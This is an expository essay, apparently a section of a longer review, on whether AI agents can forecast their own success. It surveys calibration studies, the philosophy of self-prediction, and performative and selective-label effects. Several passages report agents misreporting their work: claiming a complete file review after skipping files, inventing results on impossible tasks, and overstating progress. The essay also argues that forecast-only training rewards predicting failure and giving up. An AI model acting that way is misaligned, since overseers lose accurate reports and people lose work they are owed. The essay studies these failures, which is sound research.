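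## Whether AI agents know how likely they are to succeed

The four views also disagree about how much an agent's own estimate of its chances is worth. This matters most for agents built on language models, which will state a probability of success for any task if asked. As agents D and A showed in the first section, a supervisor can correct forecasts that are all too high if they rank the tasks well, but not if they fail to separate successes from failures. In that case, the supervisor may as well use the agent's past success rate.

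The doughnut truck's forecast is a share of simulated trips, but a language model generates its forecast as it generates any other text, and it can do so without working through any of the ways the task might go. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked two coding agents how many minutes they would need to rebuild various programs from scratch. Both tended to answer about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 took 17.5, so Claude's forecasts looked well informed, while GPT-5.5's similar forecasts were typically about four times too long.

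Such a number can still be informative, because a model may have learned which kinds of task tend to fail. Checking whether it has requires comparing these numbers with actual results.

### Betting on their own estimates

In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, so that a model couldn't solve a task while estimating its chances. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most of them separated successes from failures better than chance, as measured by AUROC. More capable models did no better in general, although the more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to have a higher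 AUROC.

The second experiment turned the tasks into contracts. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed, and declining cost nothing. Each model saw nine contracts in a row and could look back at its earlier decisions and results. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, which makes the average profit per contract

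½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts every contract earns zero on average, as does one that declines every contract. A perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract. A model that ranks contracts well still earns zero on average if, like agent D, it puts every forecast above 0.5, because it then accepts every contract.

Over 512 such sequences, GPT-4.1 kept accepting about as many contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not. It had become selective enough to benefit from its existing ability to tell which contracts it would succeed at.

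Barkan and colleagues found that, given the probabilities they stated, all the models chose roughly as someone maximising expected utility would, usually with some aversion to risk. The choices were poor because the estimates were too high. The stated probabilities strongly predicted which contracts a model accepted, which is some evidence that they are related to how it chooses. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated chances of success did. The researchers attribute this to risk aversion, though the stated probabilities may instead have become a poorer guide to whatever determined its choices.

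The choice of contracts also makes the models look somewhat more overconfident than they are. A calibrated model that solves 70% of all the tasks, and forecasts 70% for each, would be 20 points too high on a set chosen so that it solves half. The first experiment avoided this problem by using the whole collection. The more informative result from the second is that every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract, after the model had seen its own failures.

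Correcting an agent's estimates may not improve its choices, because an agent may carry on even after noticing that it can't succeed. *Agentic Self-Awareness* tested agents on computer tasks altered so that nobody could properly complete them, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. An agent running on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but it stopped, gave the right reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26. Because that standard requires all three, some of the gap may come from poor explanations.

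### Reviewing finished code

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, tested agents on harder software problems, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions typically change about four files. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the existing code. Afterwards, another copy saw the proposed changes and estimated the chance that they were correct. In a variant of this review, the copy was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

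| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate before | After | After looking for bugs | AUROC before, after, and after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |

The ordinary review was 34 to 55 points too optimistic, and it barely separated good changes from bad ones. Seeing the finished work seemed to make it slightly harder to tell them apart. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. On one task, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution needed an exact setting name that the forecaster couldn't look up. The reviewer saw tidy code and gave 82%, but the code failed.

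These AUROCs are imprecise because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary review runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so the drop from 0.62 to 0.58 could easily be due to chance. The overconfidence is far too large to be explained that way.

Comparing predictions from several models would not have exposed this overconfidence. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Bias towards a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence either. In a small comparison, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's solutions above Gemini's, and each was overconfident about the other's work.

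These results support the view that past results are a better guide than an agent's own forecasts. Forecasting GPT-5.2-Codex's average success rate of 35% for every task would have given a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.23. The model's best score by any method was worse, at 0.31. For Gemini, the constant forecast would have scored 0.17 against the model's best of 0.51, and for Claude, 0.20 against 0.26. A supervisor would have needed to know the success rates in advance to get these scores, but rough guesses would have been enough to beat the agents.

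### What rescaling could and could not fix

Looking for bugs lowered the estimates, which helped because they were far too high. Kaddour and colleagues measured the drop separately for solutions that passed and solutions that failed, to check whether the search did anything more. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by 0.11 on passing solutions and 0.12 on failing ones, so the search did little more than subtract a constant. Platt scaling, the two-number correction described earlier, did this better and without a second review. It cut the expected calibration error of the ordinary review from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search.

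The 0.01 is probably too optimistic. With 100 tasks, the success rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, and a correction fitted to the same results it is tested on will automatically match their average. More importantly, the AUROC stays at 0.58 after rescaling, so the forecasts barely separate successes from failures. A well-calibrated forecaster with so little ability to tell them apart has to keep most of its forecasts near 35%, and a supervisor learns little from them except that the agent solves about a third of its tasks.

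For the other two models, the search for bugs may have added information. Claude's estimates fell by 0.16 on failing solutions and 0.08 on passing ones, and Gemini's fell by 0.18 and 0.05. On one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that a later function would drop the new field before anyone saw it, and gave the fix 25%. The fix failed. Rescaling the ordinary reviewer's estimates could not have separated this task from others it had also rated at 85%. But the difference between failing and passing solutions was not statistically significant for either model. The search also roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

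### As the work proceeds

The evidence is mixed on whether coding agents learn something useful as they work, as those who want agents to revise their forecasts during a task assume. Kaddour and colleagues showed their forecasting agents the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each attempt. Average confidence fell as the work went on, from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. The researchers call this "cold feet" because confidence fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed. Claude's fell slightly more on the successes.

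Claude's figures show how an average can mislead. Its average forecast matched the true success rate of 27% somewhere between the halfway and three-quarter points. A supervisor who checked only the average then would have thought the agent well informed, but its AUROC meanwhile dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

Barkan and colleagues had seen confidence move the other way. In their third experiment, ten models worked through 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value, because their confidence climbed faster on problems they would solve than on problems they would fail, but eventually caught up on the failures. When asked for a final estimate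 after submission, several Sonnet models separated successes from failures significantly better than they had late in the task. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, separated them significantly better in their final estimate than in their first. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

Confidence may have risen in one study and fallen in the other because the two groups asked different questions of different agents. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned an observer and prompted it to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. An observer that sees half-finished code may rate it lower simply because it is unfinished.

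### When the agent can see the result

Late assessments look better in a study of household tasks. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, each controlling a simulated figure that moves through furnished rooms. In each round, the agent receives a camera image and a list of the objects in view, then picks an action. A typical task is to clean a stain with a mop and then sit down. In about half of the runs, the simulator interfered at least once without giving an error message, for example by making the figure drop what it was holding.

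Before starting, the agent listed the task requirements it expected to have met by the end. Afterwards, it listed the ones it thought it had met. It also rated its confidence that each list was exactly right. For all eight models, the lists made afterwards were more accurate, although they still tended to include requirements the agent had not met. The table shows the calibration error and AUROC of the confidence ratings. For the rescaled figures, the researchers fitted a version of Platt scaling on some tasks and tested it on others.

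| Model | Calibration error before, then after the task | The same, rescaled | AUROC before, then after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35, then 0.27 | 0.08, then 0.09 | 0.87, then 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14, then 0.14 | 0.08, then 0.11 | 0.74, then 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34, then 0.19 | 0.08, then 0.12 | 0.77, then 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26, then 0.09 | 0.13, then 0.09 | 0.76, then 0.84 |
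| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34, then 0.13 | 0.09, then 0.09 | 0.80, then 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49, then 0.33 | 0.07, then 0.10 | 0.72, then 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55, then 0.35 | 0.13, then 0.14 | 0.81, then 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40, then 0.22 | 0.10, then 0.13 | 0.77, then 0.74 |

All these AUROCs are well above chance, so the rescaled forecasts are useful here, even those made before the task. After the task, the lists were more accurate and the raw forecasts were less overconfident, but the average AUROC rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, and it fell for three models. After rescaling, the early forecasts were about as well calibrated as the late ones.

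Their data also include an extreme case of how confidence ratings can be well calibrated but barely separate right judgements from wrong ones. Gemini judged whether the latest action had helped and rated its confidence in each judgement. Those ratings had an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Rescaling reduced their calibration error to 0.0003 by giving them all nearly the same value, close to the share of judgements that were right.

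During the task, the agents' forecasts of the final result became more accurate, but their estimates of current progress became more inflated. In the last third of a run, the models overstated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 points. One agent that was supposed to eat bread picked up an eggplant, ate it and reported progress with 96% confidence. Another dropped its bread, saw its empty hand and concluded that it had finished eating, although the bread was visible on the floor.

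When an agent wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, the share of the task it expected to complete rose by 31 points on average, and the accuracy of its forecasts fell by 27 points. Most revisions improved the forecast, though, and on average they raised accuracy by 36 to 59 points, depending on the model. Agents also became less confident after the simulator returned a message that an action was impossible.

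### Why the studies disagree

The most likely reason is that the household agent can often see whether it has succeeded, for example whether a stain is gone. A software fix has to pass hidden tests, and a reviewer who only reads the code never sees the results. Yang and colleagues also let the agent assess its own work with access to its full history, whereas the reviewers in the coding study had only the finished changes.

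Before a household task, an agent can't know that the simulator will knock the mop out of its hands. Some of the improvement in its forecasts afterwards therefore comes from learning about the accident, and would occur even if its earlier forecasts were as good as possible. The coding agents' work wasn't deliberately disrupted in this way.

The two studies also use different measures. The household AUROCs measure whether an agent knows when its judgement is right, while the coding scores measure whether it knows when it will succeed, so a household score of 0.80 is not directly comparable with a coding score of 0.58. If an agent fails to close a door and reports, with 99% confidence, that the door is still open, Yang and colleagues count this as a correct and confident judgement. In the coding study, the agent would have had to express the same knowledge as a 1% chance of success. The two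 measures are closest before the task, when the household agents mostly expected to meet every requirement, so their confidence was close to a stated chance of success. Even then the household scores are higher. This may be partly because the tasks ranged from waving a hand to jobs with several ordered steps, and an agent can score well by noticing which are easy.

A supervisor who relies on an assessment made after the task should also check what it is based on. The Tara Research team (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files. In 68% of runs the agent did not open every file, and in 80% of those its final message either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that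 had read everything. The log showed which files the agent had skipped, so an assessment based on the log could have accounted for them.

### Too optimistic about quality, too pessimistic about time

Agents' overconfidence about success does not extend to everything they predict about their work. In AgentTime's main experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them on the same tasks in separate sessions with no time limit.

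| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Typical ratio of forecast to actual time | Typical size of miss, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 times |

People usually underestimate instead, as the students did with their theses. The models may overestimate because they learned about durations from human writing, and people take longer than software agents to do the same work. But when the researchers asked in an earlier test how long a skilled professional would need, the answers were three to four times longer than the agents' estimates for themselves. The agents therefore allow for their own speed, though apparently not enough.

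These three agents distinguished long tasks from short ones, unlike the two that kept answering an hour and a half. When a task took ten times longer, Sol and Fable forecast a time about eight times longer. Sol therefore mainly overestimates by a steady factor, and dividing its forecasts by three would remove most of the bias, though individual forecasts would still often be off by a factor of two or more.

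The earlier tests also asked agents to score their finished programs from 0 to 100, without access to the official tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overrated their work by 20 points on average, even though GPT-5.5 was much too pessimistic about how long the same tasks would take. Among the later models, Sol overrated its programs, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to work that earned less than 50. Opus 5 usually underrated its programs, typically by more than ten points.

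### Have newer models improved?

Developers have since replaced most of the models that Barkan, Kaddour and their colleagues tested. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on their successors, using 26 engineering tasks such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. Fourteen models attempted each task eight times, over several hours. They could test their work on practice cases, but hidden cases determined the score, which runs from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of the best attainable result. For 21 of the tasks, each model then read the log of its own attempt and forecast its score on the hidden cases, along with a range that it gave an 80% chance of containing that score.

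All 14 models were too optimistic, by 21 points on average. Gemini 4 Argon was the worst, at 40 points. The ranges contained the true score only 55% of the time, and when they missed, the score was nearly always below the range. The agents expected to score 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases than on the practice cases, but they actually scored about 18 points lower. Underestimating this drop accounts for roughly 12 of the 21 points, and the rest comes from overestimating their scores on the practice cases. In half of the attempts, the agent had noted a risk that its work might not hold up on new cases, but its forecasts for those attempts were just as inflated.

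The researchers gave two models an extra hour on finished solutions to two tasks. In half of the runs, they told the models to validate every change on the practice cases, but those runs scored no better than the others. Cole and colleagues argue that an agent's checks resemble the cases it already has, so the checks miss the same faults as those cases.

But the forecasts did help identify the better attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight achieved 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. Choosing by the practice score achieved 50%. Differences in difficulty can't explain this, because the attempts compared were at the same task. However, the agents had a complete log to read, which a forecaster does not have at the start.

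The 21-point error probably overstates how wrong these models are about ordinary work. The researchers rejected any task on which a leading model averaged at least two-thirds of the possible improvement. A forecaster who was right about engineering tasks in general would be too optimistic about a set that excludes the ones agents do well.

*Blind Spots* (2026) reports models' forecasts of their own success on command-line tasks, made before they started work. Every model overestimated its success rate, by 13 points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 38 for Qwen3.5-9B, a small one. All the models apparently recognized that a second set of tasks was harder and lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew by two or three points.

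Some recent models are too cautious in some of their forecasts. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents designed experiments and stated the probability of a result they had registered in advance. The GPT-6 models and Muse Spark 1.3 gave probabilities that were too high, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. Both Claude models were overconfident in the engineering study, but the findings don't conflict, because getting a registered result is different from succeeding at a task. A correction learned from one kind of forecast could therefore make another kind worse. For example, a supervisor who had learned from engineering work to lower Opus 5.5's probabilities would make its experimental forecasts less accurate.

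The same researchers tested whether agents can forecast their own success better than an outside model can. They gave the outside model the paper that each agent had started from and the descriptions of the planned experiments, but none of the agent's reading or searches. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the agents', and the difference in Brier score, 0.006, could be due to chance. Both did better than a base rate from other experiments, which scored 0.240 against 0.192 for the agents. The average of six outside models did better still, at 0.179. The agents' forecasts were therefore useful, but a supervisor could have got equally good ones from an outside model.

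### Measurements that would help

If the argument above is right, late assessments should be better than early ones only when the agent can see the result. Researchers could test this by running the same coding tasks twice, once with the deciding tests available to the agent and once with them hidden. In the household simulator, they could withhold the final camera image from half of the agents. At every stage, every agent should estimate how likely the whole attempt is to succeed, so that scores from different kinds of task are comparable.

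Researchers should have each agent attempt each task several times, so that they can compare attempts at the same task and estimate the agent's real chance of success on it. They should choose tasks at random, without filtering for difficulty. They should compare the agent's forecasts with its past success rate, with the forecasts of an outside model given the same log, and with step number and output length, two simple signals that did very well in Hathidara's tests.

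Such a study would have to be larger than most of those so far. For forecasts with little or no discrimination, the standard error of an AUROC computed from m successes and n failures is about

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

For GPT-5.2-Codex's 35 successes and 65 failures, this gives 0.06, which is larger than the difference between its forecasts before and after the work. With 500 successes and 500 failures, it would be 0.018, just small enough to detect a change of 0.05 between two stages.

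Researchers should also test whether a correction fitted on one kind of work still works on another kind, and after the developer updates the model. Yang and colleagues tested theirs on new tasks, but within one simulator and with the same models. If a correction still worked after such changes, a supervisor could fit it once and rely on it for unfamiliar work. Otherwise, the supervisor would need past results for each kind of task and each version of the agent, and could simply use the success rate in those results as the forecast. The agent's own estimate would then be useful only if it helped show which attempts were more or less likely than average to succeed.

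## Whether an agent can forecast results that depend on its own later choices

The four views disagree on a third question, whether an agent can forecast a result that depends on its own later decisions. Simulating a plan gives the chance of success if the agent carries the plan out. But the agent may replan halfway, give up or try harder, and its forecast may influence which it does. This is less of a problem when forecasting from past results than from simulation, because a record of past attempts already includes the ones the agent gave up on.

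### The plan's chances and the agent's chances

Holly Smith introduced philosophers' standard example in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter took it up in 1986. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If he declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If he agrees but doesn't write it, the student will get no offer. He is able to write the review, but if he agreed, he would never get round to it.

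To put numbers on a less certain version, suppose that 90% of the reviews he writes are good, but he writes only 10% of those he agrees to. His chance of producing a good review if he accepts is then

P(good review | accepts) = P(writes | accepts) × P(good review | accepts and writes) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Both figures can be correct. The 0.9 is a *conditional* forecast, which applies if he carries out the plan, while the 0.09 is an *all-things-considered* forecast, which also takes into account what he is likely to do.

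Suppose a first-rate offer is worth 100 points, a second-rate one 50 and no offer nothing, and that a bad review leads to no offer. Declining is worth 50 points. Accepting is worth 90 if he is sure to write the review, but only 9 given his habits. Ethicists called possibilists hold that he ought to accept because he could write the review, while actualists hold that he ought to decline because he wouldn't. Both can agree that the student will probably be let down if he accepts. A student deciding whether to rely on him needs the forecast based on his habits, which gives a 0.09 chance of a first-rate offer.

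The conditional forecast shows how much the reviewer could gain by changing his conduct. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, suggests he might raise his own stakes with a side bet. If the bet increased his chance of writing the review to 70%, the all-things-considered forecast would rise to 0.63, and accepting would be worth 63 points, more than declining. Hieronymi thinks he should decline if he has no such strategy.

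The actualists Jackson and Pargetter thought that Professor Procrastinate, who would not write the review if he accepted it, ought to decline and also ought to accept and write. They argued that he could meet both obligations, because if he did accept and write, it would be false that he wouldn't write, and the duty to decline would disappear. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) objects that this fails when his lapse is only overwhelmingly likely. Even if he wrote the review, the lapse would still have been overwhelmingly likely, so the duty to decline would remain. For the same reason, one finished review would not refute a forecast that he had a 0.09 chance of finishing it.

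The professor's two probabilities can be multiplied because an unwritten review can't be good. For most agents, though, the decision to give up depends on how the task is going. Suppose the delivery truck's plan would succeed on 80 of 100 trips if the truck always followed it, but the truck turns back on 25 trips because the gang looks close. If 15 of those 25 would have failed anyway, turning back loses only 10 successes, and 70 trips succeed. Multiplying the 0.75 chance of following the plan by its 0.8 chance of success gives 0.60, which is lower than the actual 0.70. The success rate on completed trips is 70 out of 75, or 93%, which is too high because the truck abandoned most of the trips that would have failed.

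Replanning can even make the agent succeed more often than its original plan would. If the truck tried a second route on those 25 trips instead of turning back, and 15 of them succeeded, it would complete 85 trips out of 100. To forecast this, the agent has to simulate its whole decision process, including when it changes its plan. That takes more computation because each simulated trip may contain many rounds of planning.

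### Predicting a choice that is still open

An all-things-considered forecast requires probabilities for the agent's own choices. Some philosophers deny that an agent should assign any probability to a choice while making it. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues for this from betting odds. Suppose the truck prefers the northern road to the southern one but has not yet chosen, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $10 if it goes north. The truck can buy the ticket and then go north, so it profits at any price below $10. The ticket's fair price is therefore $10, which would normally mean the truck is certain that it will go north. But Levi holds that an agent can't be choosing between two roads if it is already certain which one it will take. The truck would have only one option, so a theory of rational choice would be of no use to it.

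Levi allows that an agent could coherently assign probabilities to its own choices if it did not use them to set betting odds, but he thinks they would then be useless for deciding. Spohn had argued in 1977 that such probabilities play no useful part in deliberation.

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) describes Joyce's reply that the betting argument shows only that these probabilities are hard to measure. In Joyce's account, a belief about one's own decision tends to make itself true. As the northern road comes to look better, the truck grows more confident that it will decide to go north, and this confidence is itself evidence that it will. Once it is certain, it has decided. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I will probably do this" is never a reason to do it, and also thinks an agent, while choosing, may ignore evidence about what it is likely to choose.

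Liu and Price conclude that the two sides mostly disagree about words, since Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief and his opponents do not. Their conclusion is convincing because neither side counts the probability of an act as a reason for doing it.

Hájek's objections in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) bear more directly on forecasts of results. In one, a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and he knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either, even though her worrying is a result and not one of his options. The truck has the same problem if its chance of success is 0.9 by the northern road and 0.3 by the southern one. Its overall chance is 0.3 + 0.6 × P(north), so without a probability of going north, it can only place that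 chance between 0.3 and 0.9.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, accept that an agent has no forecast of its own choice while it is deciding. They compare this gap to an airport arrivals board that shows nothing while its flaps are turning. The agent will have a forecast again as soon as it has decided. Someone else can predict the choice before then, since the argument for the gap applies only to the agent who is choosing.

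It matters little to a supervisor that the truck can't give a single probability for the result before it chooses a road. Levi accepts probabilities for results given each option, and bases the choice between options on them. The truck can therefore report 0.9 for one road and 0.3 for the other before it chooses, and a single probability afterwards.

The dispute also does not rule out predicting later choices. Joyce holds that an agent is free to ignore evidence only about actions it is deliberating about now. In 1929, Ramsey allowed that a person can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" as a factual question about a future self. When Procrastinate decides whether to accept, the writing is still weeks away, so he can use his record to predict whether he will do it, as a colleague would. An agent can do the same for the decisions it will face halfway through a task.

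But such a prediction can become an excuse. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), Stephen White describes a friend who expects to gamble away a windfall and insists that he is only predicting what he will do. Hieronymi discusses another of White's characters, Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre reveals a friend's secret now, for his own advantage, because he would almost certainly reveal it eventually. Hieronymi argues that it is acceptable to plan around one's own weakness, but not for the same bad reasons that make the weakness a fault. Procrastinate passes this test if he declines for the student's sake, but an agent fails it if it abandons a hard task at once to save effort because it expects to abandon the task later.

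### Forecasts that change what they predict

An agent that gives up because it expects to fail makes its forecast come true. Suppose an agent continues a task only if its forecast chance of success is at least 0.5, and succeeds 70% of the time when it continues. If it forecasts 0.7, it will continue and succeed 70% of the time. If it forecasts 0, it will give up and always fail. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and an agent that starts by forecasting 0 will never see evidence against that forecast. Forecasting 0 also gets a better Brier score, 0 instead of 0.21, so an agent trained only to forecast accurately would do best to predict failure and give up.

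*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of its examples, a bank considers a borrower risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can defeat it. In 1954, Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence events and still come true.

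Perdomo and colleagues call a model *stable* if it is still the best model for the outcomes that result from using it. They illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics applies to a truck that gets more support from its dispatcher when its forecast is better. Suppose its chance of success is 0.6 + 0.2f, where f is the forecast. If it forecasts 0.5, it will succeed 70% of the time. If it then forecasts 0.70, it will succeed 74% of the time, and if it forecasts 0.74, the rate will be 74.8%. The forecasts settle at 0.75, where

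f = 0.6 + 0.2f

A forecast of 0.75 is therefore stable and calibrated, but it does not have the lowest squared error. If the truck forecasts 0.83, the extra support raises its success rate to 77%. The forecast is then about six points too high, but the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because the outcome is slightly more predictable. The earlier proof that honest reporting is best under a reward based on squared error depended on the report not affecting the agent's chances. When the report does affect them, the same reward can encourage overconfidence.

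Repeated updating settles in this example because each change in the forecast changes the success rate by only a fifth as much. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining reaches a single stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. They also show that retraining can fail to settle if any of these conditions is missing.

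Another of their examples has no stable forecast, as with the gang that sets an ambush only when the truck is confident. The agent fails whenever it forecasts a chance of success of 0.5 or higher, and succeeds whenever its forecast is lower. A coding agent would behave this way if it skipped its tests when confident and then always failed, but ran them when unsure and then always succeeded. If it set each forecast to match the last result, its forecasts would alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Forecasting exactly 0.5 gives the lowest squared error, but that forecast is still wrong because the agent then skips its tests and fails.

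In a sense, an agent can get around this by choosing its forecast at random. If it tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and 0.499, it will succeed half the time, and a tester who rounds forecasts to the nearest percentage point will find it perfectly calibrated. Perdomo proves that, given enough data, randomised forecasts can pass a chosen set of calibration tests to within a small error, however outcomes respond to them. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. A supervisor who reads "50%" every time can't tell which attempts will succeed. It would be more useful to make the agent run its tests regardless of its forecast, so that the forecast no longer affects the result.

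### Results that declined tasks never produce

A forecast can also affect which results anyone sees. If an agent declines every task with a poor forecast, nobody finds out how those tasks would have gone. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of an employer who learns how well candidates perform only by hiring them. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, the researchers could score the models' refusals because they had already tested the models on every task, but a supervisor usually doesn't have those results.

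Suppose an agent considers 1,000 tasks. It forecasts a 0.7 chance of success for 600 of them and 0.3 for the other 400, and accepts only those with a forecast of at least 0.5. Its real chance is 0.7 on the first group but 0.6 on the second, so it would succeed at about 660 tasks if it attempted them all. It will succeed at about 420 of the 600 it accepts, as forecast, and its record will contain no sign that it badly underrates its chances on the other 400. From this record alone, the supervisor can conclude only that the agent would have succeeded at between about 420 and 820 of the 1,000 tasks.

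An agent gets no results from the actions it avoids, so it is less likely to discover excessive caution than overconfidence. Similarly, a planner may never try an open road that its model shows as closed. Bad luck alone can cause such an error. A truck that would succeed on 60% of its trips to a new district has a 6% chance of failing on the first three. If the agent then lowers its forecast to 20% and stops sending the truck there, it will never learn that those failures were bad luck.

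*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a single round of retraining on only the accepted tasks can move a model as far from the right one as the range of allowed models permits, even if outcomes don't respond to the forecasts at all. In the paper's example, retold here with the truck, 90% of requested trips are to the south of town, 10% are to the north, and every trip would succeed. The model can raise the northern forecast above 0.5 only by lowering the southern one by the same amount, and it can't make the southern forecast the higher of the two. Given the results of all trips, the best it could do is forecast 0.5 for both. But if its northern forecast starts slightly above 0.5 and the truck accepts only trips with forecasts of at least 0.5, the model will be retrained only on northern trips, all of them successful. Retraining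 then pushes the northern forecast as high as it will go and the southern one correspondingly close to zero.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses what the supervisor knows about declined tasks, such as lower and upper limits of 20% and 70% on their success rate. The model trains on real results for accepted tasks and on a near-worst-case estimate of its error for declined ones. In a lending simulation, this performed nearly as well as retraining with every result available. The method's guarantee is weaker when the limits are wide, and a supervisor who knows nothing about the declined tasks has to set the limits at 0 and 100%.

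The supervisor needs further assumptions to estimate the missing success rate exactly. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that acceptance is unrelated to the result among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of acceptance. An agent that applies a fixed cutoff to forecasts based on recorded features meets the first assumption but not the second. A human dispatcher who also uses unrecorded knowledge may violate the first.

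Occasional random acceptance satisfies both. Suppose the supervisor makes the agent attempt a random 10% of the tasks it would have declined. Of the 400 tasks with a forecast of 0.3, it attempts 40 and succeeds at about 24. If the forecast were right, it would be expected to succeed at 12, with a standard error of about 3, so the supervisor can be fairly sure that the forecast is too low. Each of the 40 attempts represents ten such tasks, so the estimated total is 420 + 10 × 24 = 660 successes. Pooling all 640 attempts would give a success rate of 69%, which is too high because the pool underrepresents the tasks the agent would have declined.

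Each success earns one point and each failure loses one, so these 40 trials would lose about 16 points if the forecast of 0.3 were correct. Since the real chance is 0.6, they earn about 8 points instead, and accepting all such tasks in future would earn about 80 points per 1,000 tasks considered. The supervisor has to choose the trials at random. If the agent picks them, it may choose the declined tasks that look most promising, and their results will be weak evidence about the rest.

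Tasks should not be accepted at random where a failure could injure someone or destroy the truck. A supervisor could run such trials in a simulator or with a person ready to intervene, but the results would then apply to the simulator or to the supervised agent. Even where real trials are safe, the agent may not try as hard on a task it expects to fail. The agent that gives up whenever its forecast is below 0.5 would fail every trial of a task for which it had forecast 0, and the forecast would appear correct. The supervisor would also have to make it finish some of the tasks it wants to abandon to discover that it could succeed 70% of the time.
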